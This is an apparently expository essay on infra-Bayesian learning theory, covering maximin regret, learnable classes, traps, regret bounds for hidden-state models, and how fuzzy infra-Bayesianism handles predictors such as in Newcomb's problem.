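Appel and Kosoy consider an agent that makes T decisions in a row. In each round it chooses an action, receives an observation and calculates its loss from the two. A model M gives each action a credal set of distributions over observations. Let v(M) be the smallest loss that the agent can guarantee in a round by choosing a single action, if M is true. Converted from rewards to losses, the maximin regret of an algorithm π against M is

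Reg(π, M, T) = max over environments consistent with M of E[L₁ + … + L_T] − T × v(M)

where Lₜ is the loss in round t.

Suppose the agent chooses between two arms. Under a model called Wide, the left arm's expected loss can be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 in each round, and the right arm's is exactly 0.5. The right arm gives the better guarantee, so v(Wide) = 0.5.

| Algorithm | Largest expected loss over 100 rounds | Regret against Wide |
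|---|---|---|
| Always right | 50 | 0 |
| Toss a coin each round | 55 | 5 |
| Always left | 60 | 10 |

Suppose the left arm's expected loss is in fact 0.3 in every round. An agent that always chooses right loses 50 when it could have lost 30, but it has no regret against Wide, because someone who knew only that Wide was true would also have chosen right.

Regret appears once the agent has a sharper hypothesis. Under a model called Narrow, the left arm's expected loss lies between 0.2 and 0.4, so v(Narrow) = 0.4. The environment is consistent with both Wide and Narrow, so both models are true. Always choosing the right arm now has a regret of at least 10 against Narrow. As Appel and Kosoy note, an algorithm with low regret against every model in a class does at least about as well as the most favourable true model guarantees. Here that is an average loss of about 0.4 or less. Adding a model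 with the interval [0.2, 0.3] would lower the figure to 0.3. If the left arm's expected loss were 0.6 instead, only Wide would be true, and the agent would have to keep its average loss close to 0.5.

Nature can choose losses that mislead the agent. Suppose the left arm has a loss of 0.3 for 1,000 rounds and 0.6 from then on. Narrow is then false, so the benchmark is 0.5. An agent that plays the arm with the lowest average loss so far will stay with the left arm for another 2,000 rounds, until that arm's average reaches 0.5. The agent's own average loss is then also 0.5, so it has done no worse than the benchmark. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* uses this argument to prove that an agent can learn any countable class of imprecise bandits. The agent also has to try the other arms, at a frequency that falls towards zero.

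### Learnable classes

Appel and Kosoy call a class of models learnable if some algorithm has a regret of at most a constant times Tᵖ against every model in the class, where T is the number of rounds and p is below 1. The regret per round then shrinks towards zero. With p = 1/2 and a constant of 1, for example, the regret is at most 10 after 100 rounds, or 0.1 per round, and at most 100 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round. If regret grows in proportion to T, the average regret per round stays the same however long the agent has to learn.

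*Performance guarantees* uses the other definition, which has a discount γ instead of a fixed number of rounds. A class of laws is learnable if the agent can choose a policy for each γ so that its regret against every law in the class goes to zero as γ goes to 1. Raising γ gives the agent more time to explore. Fifty steps of exploration can raise the normalised loss by as much as 0.39 if γ is 0.99, but by at most 0.005 if γ is 0.9999.

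This definition is more lenient because it sets no rate and lets the agent learn some laws much more slowly than others. A countably infinite class is therefore learnable whenever all its finite subsets are. The agent lists the laws and prepares only for the first n, with n growing as γ approaches 1. Every law is eventually among the first n, although the agent may need an immense lifetime to reach one far down the list.

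Vanishing regret doesn't always mean that the agent has learned something useful. In the tiger model, when γ is 0.9, the worst-case loss is 0.42 for permanent patrols and 0.64 for permanent inaction. When γ is 0.999, the losses are 0.985 and 0.995, because even a patrolled population eventually dies out and a very patient agent cares mostly about the years after that. A group that never patrols therefore has vanishing regret against this model.

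### A prior over laws

If the agent has a prior over laws, it can average its regrets. Let ζ(Λ) be the prior weight of the law Λ. The Bayesian regret of a policy π is

Σ ζ(Λ) × (worst-case loss of π under Λ − smallest worst-case loss of any policy under Λ)

The policy that minimises this sum is called infra-Bayes-optimal. Suppose the class is countable and every law in it has positive weight. The regret against a single law is at most the Bayesian regret divided by that law's weight, so if the Bayesian regret is 0.001, the regret against a law of weight 0.01 is at most 0.1. If the Bayesian regret goes to zero, so does the regret against each law, and the converse also holds. An infra-Bayes-optimal policy therefore learns any such class that is learnable. But finding this policy usually takes too much computation, so theorems that cover every low-regret policy are more useful than theorems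 about the optimal one.

A commenter on Gelb's introduction to these definitions found them strangely complicated because they stack three kinds of mixture: a probability distribution over laws, Knightian uncertainty within each law, and probability distributions again inside the credal sets. The commenter asked why the law should be chosen by chance when everything within it is judged by the worst case. Kosoy replied that the definitions are direct analogues of Bayesian regret and worst-case regret, which are both standard in classical theory. Bayesian regret measures how far a policy falls short of one chosen with knowledge of the true hypothesis. She added that the prior is optional, since her papers with Appel bound the regret against every law in a class at once. A prior is useful for very large classes, where no single bound can hold for all the laws because complex ones take longer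 to learn. Giving complex laws less weight in the prior also gives less weight to the agent's regret against them.

Vinayak Pathak suggested a simpler scheme, in which the agent has a credal set of priors over ordinary environments and minimises its largest expected regret under any prior in the set. That quantity is Bayesian regret if the set contains one prior and worst-case regret if it contains every prior. Pathak dropped the idea when someone replied that it doesn't address non-realizability. In Kosoy's example of a sequence whose every second bit is zero, ordinary regret compares the agent with a policy chosen with knowledge of every bit, including those the agent can't compute, so no agent could match it. Regret against a law compares the agent only with what someone who knew about the zeros could guarantee.

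### The best policy in hindsight

Research on learning against adversaries more often measures regret against the best fixed policy in hindsight, given what the adversary actually did. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang et al., 2020) proves that keeping this regret low is infeasible in games with many steps if the learner can't see the opponent's moves. Learning an infra-MDP is a problem of this kind, since the agent sees the next state but not which distribution nature chose.

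The proof uses a combination lock. The agent is always in one of two rooms and chooses one of two doors, H times per episode. A fixed secret string of H bits determines the right door for each room at each step. The opponent draws a new random string for every episode. The right door leads to the room given by the opponent's next bit, and the wrong door leads to the other room. After one wrong door, the agent can't get back on the right path in that episode, and it can't tell that this has happened, because both rooms are equally likely whichever door it takes. Only the loss at the end gives any information about whether all H choices were right.

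In hindsight, the best policy follows the secret string and succeeds in every episode. The agent has to find that string among 2ᴴ possibilities. Tian and colleagues show that regret after K episodes is at least on the order of √(2ᴴK) or K, whichever is smaller. The agent therefore keeps losing at a constant rate until K is on the order of 2ᴴ, which is about a billion for 30-step episodes. More computing power would not help, because the agent lacks information about the string.

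Appel and Kosoy cite this impossibility theorem as their reason for using maximin regret. In the game with the lock, the opponent can also withhold the better outcome whatever the agent does. The agent can't guarantee that outcome, so its regret for missing it is zero. But if the modeller adds one hypothesis for each secret string, the true hypothesis guarantees the better outcome to a policy that follows the string, and the difficulty returns. Maximin regret therefore avoids the theorem only if the class excludes such hypotheses.

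Rock-paper-scissors shows the drawback of the weaker benchmark. Suppose the loss is 0 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 1 for a defeat. The table gives the average loss that the learner must match under each benchmark.

| What the opponent does | Best fixed choice in hindsight | Opponent limited to policies it has used | Any opponent, simultaneous moves | Any opponent, moving second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
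| Always rock | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Rock in half the rounds, paper in the others | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Each choice in a third of the rounds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Tian and colleagues use the benchmark with simultaneous moves. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that picks at random meets this benchmark against an opponent who always plays rock, even though paper would win every round. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*, consider it too weak and propose the empirical Nash value, the benchmark in the third column. This value restricts the opponent to the policies it actually played, so it equals the hindsight benchmark when the opponent never changes. They show that a learner can still meet the empirical Nash value in the long run, whatever the opponent does.

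They also note that Appel and Kosoy's benchmark is weaker than Tian and colleagues', because it lets the opponent respond to the learner's current action. The last column shows this weaker benchmark, under which a learner who loses every round has no regret. *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (2026), a later paper by the same group, adds that Appel and Kosoy's learner also faces a more powerful adversary. An opponent who actually moved second would win every round, so no stricter benchmark would be fair. Infra-Bayesian agents can also recover some of the loss by holding more hypotheses. If the class includes the model "the opponent always plays rock", the first row's benchmark falls from 1 to 0.

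### Traps

Some classes are not learnable by any of these standards. In an example from *Performance guarantees*, the agent's first move is to press one of two buttons. One sends it permanently to Heaven, where it has no losses, and the other to Hell, where it has the largest possible loss at every step. Under one hypothesis the left button leads to Heaven, and under the other the right button does. Whichever button the agent presses, its regret is close to 1 under one of the hypotheses. Choosing by coin toss gives a regret of about one half under both. A longer lifetime doesn't help, because the agent gets no evidence before this move and can't undo it afterwards.

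Such an irrevocable mistake is called a trap. Credal sets don't prevent traps, because an ordinary environment is also a law, and the same two hypotheses cause the same problem for an infra-Bayesian agent. A modeller could merge the hypotheses into a single law that allows either arrangement of the buttons. Both buttons would then have a worst-case loss of about 1, so pressing either would cause no regret. But the agent would be no better off, because the merger only raises the benchmark loss from about 0 to about 1.

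With a prior, the agent can still choose sensibly. If it gives the first hypothesis a probability of 0.9, pressing the left button reduces its Bayesian regret to about 0.1. But the regret stays there however patient the agent is, so the theory determines a choice without guaranteeing a good outcome.

Learning theorems exclude traps by assumption. Many divide time into episodes, each with a fresh start, and others require that the agent can get from any state to any other. *Performance guarantees* gives the rule of thumb that a class is learnable if no mistake made over a short period is too harmful under any of its hypotheses. The real world doesn't meet this condition, most obviously because agents can die. A conservation group can't test whether its last tigers would survive without patrols and then start again if they don't.

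### How much do the new guarantees add?

The case for infra-Bayesianism depends on what happens when no hypothesis describes the world exactly. *Performance guarantees* tests this with agents that have low regret inside their hypothesis class but a strange fault outside it. As an example with illustrative losses, suppose that in each round the agent presses either a safe button or a harmful one, and the harmful one adds 0.3 to its loss. The world then shows a bit, and a 1 adds another 0.7. The buttons don't affect the bits, so the agent should always press the safe one. But its fault makes it press the harmful button for as long as the bits have alternated perfectly (0, 1, 0, 1 and so on).

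If all the agent's hypotheses are ordinary bandits, the fault hardly affects its regret, because an alternating pattern in independent bits of any fixed bias lasts little more than two rounds on average. The agent can therefore satisfy a classical guarantee despite the fault, but in a world that alternates, it presses the harmful button forever.

The fault remains in imprecise bandits. To keep the pattern going, nature must be free to choose every bit. It could then show a 1 in every round, and the agent would lose 0.7. With alternating bits, the agent loses only 0.65, of which 0.35 comes from the bits and 0.3 from the harmful button. The fault never makes the worst case worse, so an infra-Bayesian guarantee permits it too.

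Richer hypotheses do show a difference. Models with finitely many states can describe alternating bits, so suppose that the fault has a different trigger, a sequence with a 1 at every square-free position (a number not divisible by 4, 9, 16 or any larger square) and a 0 elsewhere. No exact finite-state model gives this sequence more than a vanishing probability, so a classical agent can still have the fault. But a small infra-POMDP can express the law that every bit at a position divisible by 4 or 9 is 0, with the other bits left open. Under this law, nature can show a 1 in two thirds of the rounds, and a sound agent then loses about 0.47 per round. Against the faulty agent, nature can instead produce the square-free sequence, with a 1 in about 61% of the rounds, and trigger the harmful button every time, so that the agent loses about 0.73 per round. The fault therefore causes a regret of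 about 0.26 per round, and no agent that learns the class can have the fault. The law is enough to rule it out even though it describes the sequence only partly, with no rule for the multiples of 25 or 49.

This gain comes with a problem, which *Performance guarantees* illustrates with a hot stove. Suppose an agent has learned that touching the stove always burns it, for a loss of 0.3, and has no law about anything else, which could add a loss of up to 0.7 a day. The law guarantees that an agent avoiding the stove loses at most 0.7 a day. If everything else turns out to add only 0.2, the agent can touch the stove daily and lose 0.5, which is below 0.7. The regret bound still limits the agent's loss in the worst case, but it no longer requires the agent to avoid the stove when other losses are small.

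The obvious remedy is a family of laws, one for each amount, under which the stove burns and everything else causes at most that much loss on average. The difficulty is choosing the period to average over. If each law specifies a fixed period, a world with longer and longer runs of good and bad luck, like Gelb's coin with doubling runs, will falsify all the useful ones. If the average is over the agent's whole life, the law has to depend on the discount, which learnability does not allow. If laws could depend on the discount, an agent would have to consider laws such as "the stove burns you for the first half of your life and then turns things to gold", which it could test only by burning itself for half its life.

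Kosoy answered in the comments that an agent might touch the stove because it is exploring, as chemists once did with substances that seemed pointless to handle. The post's author replied that this agent has already finished exploring the stove, and that it is odd for good weather to cancel what it has learned. Kosoy conceded that the regret bound does not rule out touching the stove, but argued that natural algorithms would not do it. Such an algorithm picks a hypothesis that fits the observations and follows an optimal policy for that hypothesis, so it would touch the stove only if doing so were optimal under some plausible hypothesis.

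Her answer is reasonable, but it weakens the original case against classical learning. A classical theorist could equally say that no natural algorithm would press a harmful button just because some bits alternate, and the fault looks contrived even by the post's own account. The stove example shows a real gap if the argument is about what theorems guarantee, but if it is about what sensible algorithms do, the case against classical learning needs better examples.

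Kosoy tried to close the gap with a stricter standard, which requires the agent to converge to a policy that stays optimal when a little noise is added to the true hypothesis. She then withdrew it because several hypotheses can be true at once, and there may be no single policy that is optimal for all of them. She tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may have to touch the stove occasionally, since it can never rule out every way that touching it might help.

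In another of the post's examples, the choice of prior matters as much as the regret bound. The bits spell out a message in Morse code, promising a long run of zeros if the agent presses the harmful button for a while. The promise is false, and the next message makes a bigger one. A Bayes-optimal agent can be fooled for much of its life if its prior favours hypotheses in which the promises are true and contains no other good explanation for the messages. An infra-Bayes-optimal agent can be fooled too. It reasons that if nature had a choice, it would show ones instead of messages, so some law must be forcing nature to write the messages and keep the promises.

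A simplicity prior may prevent this in both theories. For the classical theory, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in 2011 that Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor whose prior favours short programs, learns that every second bit of a sequence is fixed even if no program can compute the other bits. Kosoy uses nearly the same example to motivate infra-Bayesianism. However, Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, and it is unknown whether the result still holds if the regular bits are slightly noisy. An infra-Bayesian agent can learn the same regularity from a hypothesis with three states.

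*Performance guarantees* concludes that the guarantees proved so far are "pretty weak" but better than the classical ones. It is sceptical that any class of laws is both small enough for an agent to compute with and detailed enough to account for most of the good things that happen to the agent. Kosoy thinks such a class probably exists, because deep learning shows that simple algorithms can do well across very different domains, and she expects a rich and tractable prior to explain this mathematically. Deep learning's success is evidence that the world has regularities simple algorithms can find, but no one has yet written down such a prior.

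## What is known about learning when the state is hidden?

Nobody appears to have published a regret bound for infra-POMDPs. Appel and Kosoy prove one for infra-MDPs, and it grows with the square root of the number of episodes. One of their motivating examples, a self-driving car whose sensors cover only its neighbourhood, has hidden states, but they don't derive a bound for it. In recent work on learning with uncertain or adversarial transitions, such as *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025) and *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026), the learner also sees the state. The evidence about hidden states therefore comes from ordinary POMDPs, games, and applying Appel and Kosoy's general theorems to a new case.

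### A lock that gives no feedback

No method can learn every infra-POMDP quickly, because infra-POMDPs include all ordinary POMDPs, and no method can learn every POMDP quickly. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard counterexample, which it credits to Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2016) and Jin and colleagues (2020).

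The counterexample is a combination lock with two hidden states, good and bad. Each episode has H steps and starts in the good state. At each of the first H − 1 steps, the agent picks one of A actions. One action keeps the lock in the good state, and any other moves it to the bad state for the rest of the episode. The agent sees the same thing in both states until the last step, when its loss is 0 in the good state and 1 in the bad state.

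The observations in this lock carry no information, so it is hard to learn even without the opponent that the lock of Tian and colleagues needed to scramble what the agent saw. With two actions and 11 steps, the lock has 1,024 combinations, and an agent that tries them one by one needs about 512 episodes on average. With 31 steps, it needs more than 500 million. No algorithm can avoid this exponential growth. *Posterior Sampling-based Online Learning for Episodic POMDPs* (2023) compares the lock, with A actions and H steps, to a bandit with Aᴴ⁻¹ arms. It then modifies the lock to prove a lower bound on total regret, which the earlier results on the number of episodes did not directly give.

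As with the buttons that lead to Heaven or Hell, merging all the locks into one infra-POMDP would reduce the regret to almost zero without helping the agent open the lock.

The lock shows that learning can be extremely slow, but for any fixed H, the agent eventually finds the combination and its regret stops growing.

### Treating each policy as one action

In Appel and Kosoy's framework, an "action" can be a policy for a whole episode, and the "observation" is the resulting trajectory. This also works when states are hidden, as long as the trajectory contains only what the agent saw and did. The copolicies then give each policy a credal set of distributions over trajectories.

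The agent must be able to calculate its loss from the trajectory. The tiger group with cameras can't do this unless each episode ends with a census that shows which years had no tigers.

Suppose there are K policies, N hypotheses and T episodes. The following bound is derived from Appel and Kosoy's theorems but is not one of the applications they present.

1. Their general algorithm combines an estimate of the environment with a rule for choosing actions. Its regret is at most 2T × D(ε), plus terms of order √(T ln T). Here ε is √(ln(2N√T)/T), and D(ε) is roughly the regret per episode that the agent may have to accept while it can't tell apart hypotheses whose predictions differ by about ε.
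2. With K policies, D(ε) is at most 2ε√K. If a hypothesis guarantees a lower loss for some policy than the agent's estimate predicts, the two also disagree about the trajectories that the policy produces, so trying the policy provides evidence. The agent tries every policy occasionally, and tries those with higher estimated losses less often. The usual calculation for bandits with K arms then goes through, with the distance to a single distribution replaced by the distance to the nearest member of the credal set.
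3. Together, these give a regret of at most 4√(KT ln(2N√T)) plus the smaller terms. Apart from a factor that depends on the logarithm of T, this is of order √(KT ln N).

Any finite class of episodic infra-POMDPs is therefore learnable if the agent can calculate its losses. The number of hypotheses, N, matters little because only its logarithm enters the bound, but the number of policies, K, is a serious problem. If the agent has two actions and two possible observations, and makes its first move before observing anything, a deterministic policy for three steps specifies one first move, two second moves and four third moves. These seven binary decisions give K = 2⁷ = 128 policies. The last column of the table gives the number of episodes, T, after which √(KT ln N) falls to 0.1 per episode with 100 hypotheses, ignoring constants and the logarithm of T.

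| Steps | Decisions in a policy | K | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 128 | 59,000 |
| 4 | 15 | 32,768 | 15 million |
| 5 | 31 | 2.1 billion | 1 trillion |

For a small class of N hypotheses, the agent can consider just one optimal policy per hypothesis without changing any benchmark. The bound over T episodes becomes √(NT ln N). With 100 hypotheses, it falls to 0.1 per episode after about 46,000 episodes, regardless of their length. The N policies can include randomized ones, which matters because choosing actions at random can protect an agent against a hidden state.

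But useful classes are rarely that small. A class defined by ten unknown numbers, each with ten possible values, has ten billion hypotheses. The class of all two-action locks has 2ᴴ⁻¹ members, so the bound grows exponentially with H, as the lower bound requires.

When the state is visible, Appel and Kosoy's bound is of order H√(S³AT), apart from logarithms, where S is the number of states and losses are scaled so that an episode's total is at most about 1. With three states, two actions and five steps, the bound falls to 0.1 per episode after about 135,000 episodes, even though the class contains infinitely many infra-MDPs. An agent that sees the state can use what it learns in one state under one policy to judge every other policy that reaches that state. The bound with K policies doesn't take this shared information into account.

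### Observations that reveal the state

Liu, Chung and colleagues exclude the lock by requiring informative observations. Their condition uses a matrix with one column for each hidden state, listing the probability of each observation in that state. The POMDP is α-weakly revealing, for some α > 0, if the smallest singular value of this matrix (the least factor by which it can scale the length of a vector) is at least α at every step. Different distributions over the hidden states then always produce different distributions over observations.

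We can model the tigers with two states, extant and extinct. If the cameras detect a surviving population with probability 0.7, α is about 0.65. If that probability is 0.07, α is about 0.05. Without cameras, α is 0, as in the lock example.

Liu, Chung and colleagues give an algorithm that keeps every model under which the data so far are nearly as likely as under the best-fitting model. Before each episode, it picks the kept model with the lowest predicted loss and follows that model's optimal policy. Its regret is at most √T times a polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and observations, the horizon and 1/α, up to logarithmic factors. The dependence on 1/α is unavoidable. *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* (2023) proves lower bounds that depend on α and the number of observations, using a lock that does reveal its state over two steps.

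A model with more states than observations can't meet the one-step condition, but a sequence of m observations may still reveal the state. The amount of data needed to learn then grows exponentially with m, and Liu, Chung and colleagues prove that this growth is unavoidable too. Their algorithm for this case also has to try random actions, so the method they derive from it has regret of order T^(2/3) instead of √T.

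Infra-POMDPs represent noisy observations by making the observation part of the state, which can make a learning theorem harder to apply. Because the photograph is part of the state, the tiger model with cameras has three states but only two observations, so it fails the one-step condition. It passes the two-step condition because a surviving population that wasn't photographed this year, unlike an extinct one, can still appear in next year's photographs.

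No version of these results for credal sets seems to exist, and the proofs don't extend easily. One obstacle is comparing likelihoods. Suppose one hypothesis is that a coin is fair, and another allows any probability of heads on each flip. After 100 flips, the observed sequence has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰ under the first hypothesis but can have probability 1 under the second, because each outcome could have been certain. A learner that compared the hypotheses by their highest likelihoods would discard the fair coin even if it were true, and would lose the better guarantee that comes with it. The method that Appel and Kosoy's general algorithm uses to estimate the environment avoids this mistake, but nobody seems to have combined it with a revealing condition.

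The second obstacle is that nature can choose different transition probabilities in every episode, and its choice may depend on the hidden history. Liu, Chung and colleagues write the probability of a trajectory as a product of fixed matrices, which the learner learns over many episodes. An infra-POMDP has no such fixed matrices to learn.

### Nature as an unseen opponent

Research on games allows for an opponent who changes strategy. Liu, Szepesvári and Jin (2022), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games*, compare a learner's performance with the best result it could guarantee against any opponent. This comparison is close to maximin regret. They require the players' joint observations to be weakly revealing. If the learner also sees the opponent's observations and actions after each episode, its regret is again at most √T times a polynomial.

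This result can be applied to infra-POMDPs whose credal sets have finitely many corners if we treat each choice of a corner as nature's move. Nature sees the state, so the joint observations reveal it completely. But the agent would have to see every hidden state and every corner nature chose in the replay. The tiger group might learn from a census when its population died out, but not whether the risk in a given year had been 0.08 or 0.2. If the real risk was 0.14, nature didn't choose either corner in any physical sense.

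Liu, Szepesvári and Jin prove that without replays, regret can grow in proportion to the number of episodes until that number is exponential in the horizon. This can happen even when the opponent's policy is fixed and the learner knows it. In their example, the learner sees the state, but the opponent sees it only in certain places, which the learner has to avoid without knowing which they are. The example doesn't carry over to infra-POMDPs, because nature always sees the state.

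Another of their examples does apply to infra-POMDPs. It is a combination lock in which the opponent can reveal the state at any step. The game formally meets the two-step revealing condition, because two observations identify the state if the opponent reveals it. But the opponent never does, so the learner faces an ordinary combination lock and needs exponentially many episodes, even if it sees everything the opponent sees and does. A learner that knew the combination could guarantee success. The example still works if the opponent sees the state, so nature can take the opponent's role, with a credal set that contains both the revealing and the unrevealing transition.

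A revealing condition for infra-POMDPs would therefore have to hold whatever nature does. The tiger cameras satisfy such a condition if their detection rate is fixed, because nature controls the extinction risk but not the cameras. If such observations identify the state exactly, the model is an infra-MDP and Appel and Kosoy's bound applies. If they are noisy, nobody seems to have proved either an efficient bound or an exponential lower bound, even for agents that can calculate their losses.

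### Known observation probabilities and unbroken runs

Some results for POMDPs assume that the agent knows how likely each observation is in each state and has to learn only the transitions. If the tiger group knows that its cameras detect 70% of surviving populations, and it gets photographs in 56 of 100 one-year trials, it can estimate that about 80% of the populations survived.

Part of this reasoning still holds when nature can vary the risk. If every trial starts with living tigers, the share of trials with photographs, divided by 0.7, still estimates the average survival rate. A credal set contains the averages of its members, so an average outside the permitted interval is evidence against the hypothesis. The method fails over several years, because the group no longer knows which populations were alive at the start of each year, and nature can make the risk depend on events the group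 didn't see. A learning theorem would have to handle this dependence, and no such theorem seems to exist.

The two main results with known observation probabilities concern an agent that runs forever without a reset, and compare its average loss with the best possible one. *Online Learning for Unknown Partially Observable MDPs* (2021) uses posterior sampling, in which the agent repeatedly draws a model from its posterior and follows the optimal policy for that model for a while. The losses may depend on the hidden state, and the agent need not observe them. The paper proves that regret grows more slowly than time for a finite list of models whose predictions always differ by some minimum amount. For infinite classes, it assumes that the agent's beliefs approach the correct ones and that the agent can estimate the transitions. Liu, Chung and colleagues object that these assumptions remove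 much of the difficulty of learning a POMDP.

*Achieving Õ(√T) Regret in Average-Reward POMDPs with Known Observation Models* (2025) obtains this rate with an algorithm that keeps a confidence region around each action's transition probabilities and plans with the most favourable POMDP inside it.

Both methods need one true set of transition probabilities on which the data can converge. Because nature can vary its choices, there is no such set, and posterior sampling has no single belief to feed into its policy.

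Treating each policy as one action doesn't help much either, because an agent that never restarts has only one episode. It could divide its run into blocks and allow every distribution over hidden states at the start of each block. The bound for episodes would then hold, but the benchmark would be based on the worst possible start to every block. For the tigers, that means starting each block with an extinct population, so every policy would have a guaranteed loss of only 1. An unbroken run can also contain traps, which no learning method can undo.

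### When the history determines the state

Learning is much easier when the agent can work out the hidden state. Liu, Chung and colleagues discuss two classes of problems where this is possible. In a block MDP, the current observation is enough to identify the state. In an m-step decodable POMDP, which Efroni and colleagues introduced in 2022, the last few observations and actions are enough.

The same idea works with credal sets, although this too is a derivation. Suppose the last two observations and the action between them always determine the state of an infra-POMDP. With two actions and two observations, the agent can treat each of the eight possible combinations as a visible state. The result is an infra-MDP with the same guarantees, because nature could already choose differently after every history. For five steps, Appel and Kosoy's bound falls to 0.1 per episode after about 2.6 million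 episodes, compared with the trillion in the table, if the agent can calculate its losses.

In a regular decision process, the agent may need a longer memory, but it can still deduce the state. If it knows the rule for doing so, the visible-state bound applies directly. If it has several candidate rules, it can run them all at once and use their joint state. The number of joint states is the product of the rules' state counts, so three rules with four states each give 64. In Kosoy's example where every second bit is zero, an agent with regular resets doesn't need a rule, because Appel and Kosoy's models can have different credal sets at each step.

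An agent can go further and treat its whole history within an episode as the state. This turns any episodic infra-POMDP with observable losses into an infra-MDP that the agent can learn. The number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps, though the number of policies grows much faster. However, the infra-MDP drops any links between nature's choices, so in the earlier bet on two coin flips, the agent would learn to guarantee a loss of at most 0.65 rather than 0.5.

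## Can these models describe a world that predicts the agent?

So far, the hidden states have recorded facts such as whether any tigers are alive. A hidden state can also record a prediction of the agent's own behaviour, so an infra-POMDP can describe problems that no ordinary environment can.

An environment's probabilities depend only on the history and the next action, so they are the same for two policies that have acted alike so far, even if the policies would act differently later. Suppose a blackmailer can predict people and writes mostly to those who would pay. Before the agent has acted, the chance of a letter is 0.99 if the agent's policy is to pay and 0.01 if it is to refuse. An environment cannot describe this blackmailer, because the history is empty in both cases and the chance of a letter would have to be the same.

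A credal set that allows both numbers doesn't solve the problem, because nature could then choose 0.99 against an agent that refuses. The model would have to specify what happens when the agent refuses a blackmailer who predicted payment. Any outcome it specified would be arbitrary, because this blackmailer is never wrong. The model needs a way to rule the case out.

*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* defines a Newcombian problem as a function ν that takes the agent's policy for the whole episode and the observations so far, and returns probabilities for the next observation. A loss function gives each complete episode a loss between 0 and 1. Each policy's expected loss is calculated with that policy as the input to ν, and a policy is optimal if its expected loss is the smallest.

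### Probabilities that sum to less than one

A contribution on a finite set X is a function θ that gives each member of X a number between 0 and 1, with a total of at most 1. Its expected loss under a loss function L is the sum of θ(x)L(x) over all x, so missing mass (the difference between 1 and the total) adds nothing to the loss. In a fuzzy infra-POMDP, missing mass is the probability of a logical contradiction.

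Sets of contributions replace credal sets. Each set must be closed and convex, and must contain the zero contribution, which gives every outcome a mass of 0. It must also be closed downward, meaning that if it contains θ, it contains every contribution that gives no outcome more mass than θ does. This last condition never changes the worst case, because removing mass can't raise an expected loss. Any credal set becomes a set of this kind once we add all the smaller contributions.

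Suppose a set for one coin flip contains every contribution with a mass of at most 0.5 on heads and at most 0.2 on tails. If both outcomes have a loss of 1, the worst-case expected loss is 0.7. The set contains no full probability distribution, only scaled-down ones. A fair coin fits if we multiply its probabilities by 0.4, and a coin that lands heads five times in seven fits if we multiply by 0.7. Gelb treats these multipliers as degrees of membership, which is why the theory is called "fuzzy".

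A commenter on Gelb's post pointed out that missing mass can also be read the opposite way. In the commenter's research, it stands for probability that could go to any outcome, and a cautious agent assumes it goes to the worst one. The coin's worst case would then be 1 instead of 0.7. The construction depends on Gelb's favourable reading.

### A prediction inside the state

Gelb turns any Newcombian problem into a fuzzy infra-POMDP whose agent meets the problem again and again. Each hidden state consists of a predicted policy and the observations so far in the episode. The agent sees only the latest observation. There are three cases for what happens next:

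- If the action agrees with the predicted policy, ν gives the probabilities of the next observation, and the prediction stays the same.
- If the action contradicts the predicted policy, the only permitted contribution is zero. The process halts.
- At the end of an episode, nature picks a new prediction, with no restriction on which.

Nature can pick any prediction, even though the predictor is supposed to be accurate. However, as soon as the agent contradicts a false prediction, that whole history loses its mass, and any losses the agent had already incurred in it no longer count. Nature therefore gains from a false prediction only on histories where the agent happens to behave as predicted.

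Nature's freedom to choose the prediction is also necessary. Suppose the model had one fixed distribution over predictions, with a probability of 0.999 that the agent leaves a hot stove alone and 0.001 that it touches the stove. Leaving it alone has a loss of 0.1, for a cold dinner, and touching it has a loss of 1, but either loss becomes 0 if the action contradicts the prediction. The expected loss is then 0.0999 for leaving the stove alone and 0.001 for touching it, because touching almost always contradicts the prediction. So the agent would touch the stove. If nature can choose either prediction with certainty, the worst-case loss is 0.1 for leaving the stove alone and 1 for touching it, so the agent leaves it alone.

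The Nirvana trick is an earlier infra-Bayesian version of this device, in which an agent that defies a prediction goes to an imaginary state of bliss. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* gives that state an infinite reward, but acknowledges that a reward of 1 forever would be mathematically cleaner and fit learning theory better. The zero contribution is closer to the second option, because a loss of 0 is only the best result on the scale, not an infinitely good one.

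### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem that gives the class its name, and Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one. Omega, a perfect predictor, has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

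An episode has one action and two possible policies. The loss is 0 for leaving with $1 million and 1 for leaving with $1,000.

| Prediction in the hidden state | Agent takes one box | Agent takes both |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $1 million, loss 0 | Contradiction, no loss |
| Both boxes | Contradiction, no loss | $1,000, loss 1 |
| Worst case | 0 | 1 |

The agent should take one box. If it takes both, nature's best choice is the true prediction, because the false one would erase the agent's loss and an even split between the two would reduce it to 0.5. The result is the same for any number of episodes, so an agent that has this model among its hypotheses must eventually take one box to have low regret against it.

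Evidential decision theory also recommends taking one box. It picks the action with the best expected result given that the agent takes it, and taking one box is evidence that the million is there. Causal decision theory counts only the effects of an action. It recommends taking both boxes, because the money is already in place and taking both adds $1,000 whatever the opaque box holds.

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, observes that philosophers still disagree about which answer is right after 57 years of debate. He argues that causal decision theory gives the correct answer to every version of the problem once it is specified concretely, and that in one of his scenarios this answer is to take one box. He also points out that the predictor only has to be accurate enough for evidential decision theory to favour one box. With Newcomb's amounts, an accuracy just above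 50.05% is enough.

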